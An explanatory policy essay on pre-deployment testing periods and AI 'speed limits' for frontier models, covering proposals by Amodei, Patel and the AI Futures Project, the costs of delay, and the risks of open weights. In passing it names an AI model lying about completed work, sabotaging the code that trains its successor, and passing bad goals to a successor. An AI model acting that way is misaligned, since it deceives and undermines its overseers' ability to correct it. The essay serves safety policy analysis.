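Ten days is short compared with other recommendations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* says that the EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most systemic risks. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its 2025 release and spent about three of them on active evaluation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that a June 2026 US executive order asks companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release, but that participation is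 voluntary and the testing framework is confidential.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has briefly discussed a much longer lag. As annawang quotes it, companies could use AI for AI research only if they had trained it at least nine months earlier. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

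The longer the lag, the further the research models would be behind the newest ones. If an ability doubles every four months, a model nine months old has about a fifth of the newest model's ability. A research model would have about 60% with a 90-day lag and 92% with a 14-day lag.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since adopted a short version of the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes "speed limits" among five principles for legislation. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will wait 14 days and may extend that later.

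Even a 60-day wait might do little to slow AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly less capable than the new one. These figures depend on a speculative model of how AI research will speed up, but the reason for the small effect is plausible in any such model.

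A wait could still be worthwhile because it gives time for testing, and 60 days is about twice as long as the EU's Code suggests. But a rule that specifies only the number of days doesn't guarantee that the wait will produce any evidence. A company could file a hash, run its usual benchmarks on the first day and let the remaining time pass. A better rule would also require a minimum number of realistic trials, including some as long as the tasks the model will do for staff.

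Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't see whether Anthropic is keeping its promise. Safety, security and alignment work are exempt from the 14-day rule, and the company decides which projects qualify. A filed hash would prove only that certain weights existed by a certain date. To check that nobody used them for non-exempt work, an auditor would need access to the company's computing records.

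### Should the public use the model first?

A waiting period in which staff may use the model only for testing produces no evidence about real use. If testers run 100,000 conversations in 90 days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 33,000. A public service with a million conversations a day would have 90 million in the same period. If none of them were failures, and the developer could notice every failure, the bound would be 1 in 30 million.

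Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would therefore change Amodei's proposal so that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. He expects this to reveal alignment problems and to keep the public and governments informed. He also argues that anyone who considers a model too dangerous for the public should be even more worried about letting it build the next one.

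Patel accepts that companies should finish their safeguards before release, and that the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research. But he worries that companies will stop releasing their best models. A public release requires filters, legal work and training the model in skills that researchers don't need, such as designing slides. A company racing to improve its AI might prefer to skip this work and use the model privately.

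In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton likewise wants companies to use only publicly released models for internal research. He thinks the current gap between internal and public models reduces transparency and unnecessarily intensifies competition between companies.

Patel's argument is strongest for faults that would appear in both settings, such as lying about completed work. It is weaker for dangers that depend on the user. A model that would help a terrorist make a biological weapon is dangerous to release publicly, but a small group of vetted researchers may be able to use it safely if the model is otherwise well behaved. Public use is also a poor substitute for some internal tests, because seeing a model answer millions of homework questions reveals little about whether it would sabotage the code that trains its successor.

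*Beware delaying public deployment*, by a member of the AI Futures Project, considers a developer that delays a model's release but keeps using it internally. If the model has bad goals, it may pass them on to a successor that automates AI research, and by the time the public sees that successor, it could be too late to intervene. Outsiders also have less opportunity to understand current AI and prepare for it. The author tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

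The post acknowledges that delaying a release probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the short term, and that competitors can use a public model to speed up their own research. The author thinks the benefits of release usually outweigh these drawbacks but is "far from confident". The balance also varies by risk. In biology, attackers may have a larger advantage over defenders than in cybersecurity, but developers can train a model to refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much.

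The best order may therefore depend on which uses are least dangerous, rather than on who employs the users. A developer could let staff and outsiders use a model for ordinary work but bar it from AI research until the developer has enough evidence to allow that too. The AI Futures Project author also prefers that models start in settings with lower stakes than internal AI research. The developer would still have to test the model on AI research separately, because months of ordinary work would not show how it behaves there.

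### Who pays for a delay?

Companies have a financial reason to test too little. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 million a day, and delaying its release for 20 more days of testing would give a 2.5% chance of finding and fixing a fault that would otherwise cause $1 billion in damage. The delay would cost $20 million in lost income and prevent an average of $25 million in damage, so the tests are worth doing if we count everyone's losses. But if the company expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the tests would save it an average of $2.5 million, and it would release the model without them.

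Delay also deprives users of the model's benefits. If users in this example would gain a further $1 million a day from the model, the total cost of waiting would be $40 million and the extra tests would no longer be worthwhile. Some of those users may be doing medical research or fixing security flaws. A long wait is easier to justify when a failure would be severe, the tests are likely to reveal it, and people can use an older model in the meantime.

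Competition makes it harder for any single company to wait. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that when OpenAI cut its testing time in 2025, sources told the Financial Times that it wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and Anthropic adopted 14, a difference that Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes to pressure from investors and competitors.

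A legal minimum testing period would reduce this pressure because competitors under the same law would have to wait too. It would do less to reduce pressure from competitors in other countries. The minimum might also become the standard length of a test, even for a model that needed much longer.

Waiting can have benefits that don't depend on observing the model. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count isn't broken down by severity, so it doesn't show how much safer the company became. But a company can do this kind of work before the new model exists and could be stolen or misused.

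### Why published weights are different

Each step in the worked schedule depends on the developer being able to stop the deployment. The developer can't do this after publishing a model's weights, so detecting failures quickly no longer limits the harm. If people use the copies a million times a day for three years, the earlier rate of 2 failures per 100,000 interactions would produce about 21,900 failures, even if the developer noticed the first one within the hour.

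Under the step rule, publishing the model for download counts as one final stage that includes all future use. Three years at a million interactions a day is about 1.1 billion interactions. To keep the worst case to three expected failures, the developer would first need to record the same number of interactions without a failure. Even that would not be enough, because the record would describe the original model with its safeguards on, while users can retrain a downloaded copy to remove its refusals. The developer therefore has to retrain a copy in the same way before publication and test what it can do.

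*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also concludes that developers must concentrate on measures that take effect before release or keep working afterwards, because they lose the controls on how people use a hosted model once those people have its weights. For models with tolerable but significant risks, the framework suggests intermediate steps, such as giving vetted researchers access or offering a hosted version while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. These steps provide many of the benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny.

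A hosted version can show how people use the model and which safeguards they defeat. If the developer finds a serious fault, it can still decide not to publish the weights. But hosted use will not reveal everything that people might do with the weights, and some experts in the 2024 survey thought staged release was less useful if the developer would eventually publish the model anyway, since anyone planning to misuse it could wait until then.

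*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) considers ways to give people some of the freedom of a downloaded model, but not all of it. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on a server, so the developer could end access by switching off the server. However, communication between the two parts slows the model, and researchers do not yet know how easily someone could steal or reconstruct the part on the server. Developers could also lock a model to particular hardware, but it is unclear whether that would be useful for staged release.

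Controlled downloads for approved users carry a greater risk because each user receives a complete copy of the model, and a single leak can make it public. A leak can also end a hosted stage early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts that in 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A developer that plans to study hosted use for three months may also have only 12 days, so it needs to test a copy without safeguards before the hosted stage begins.
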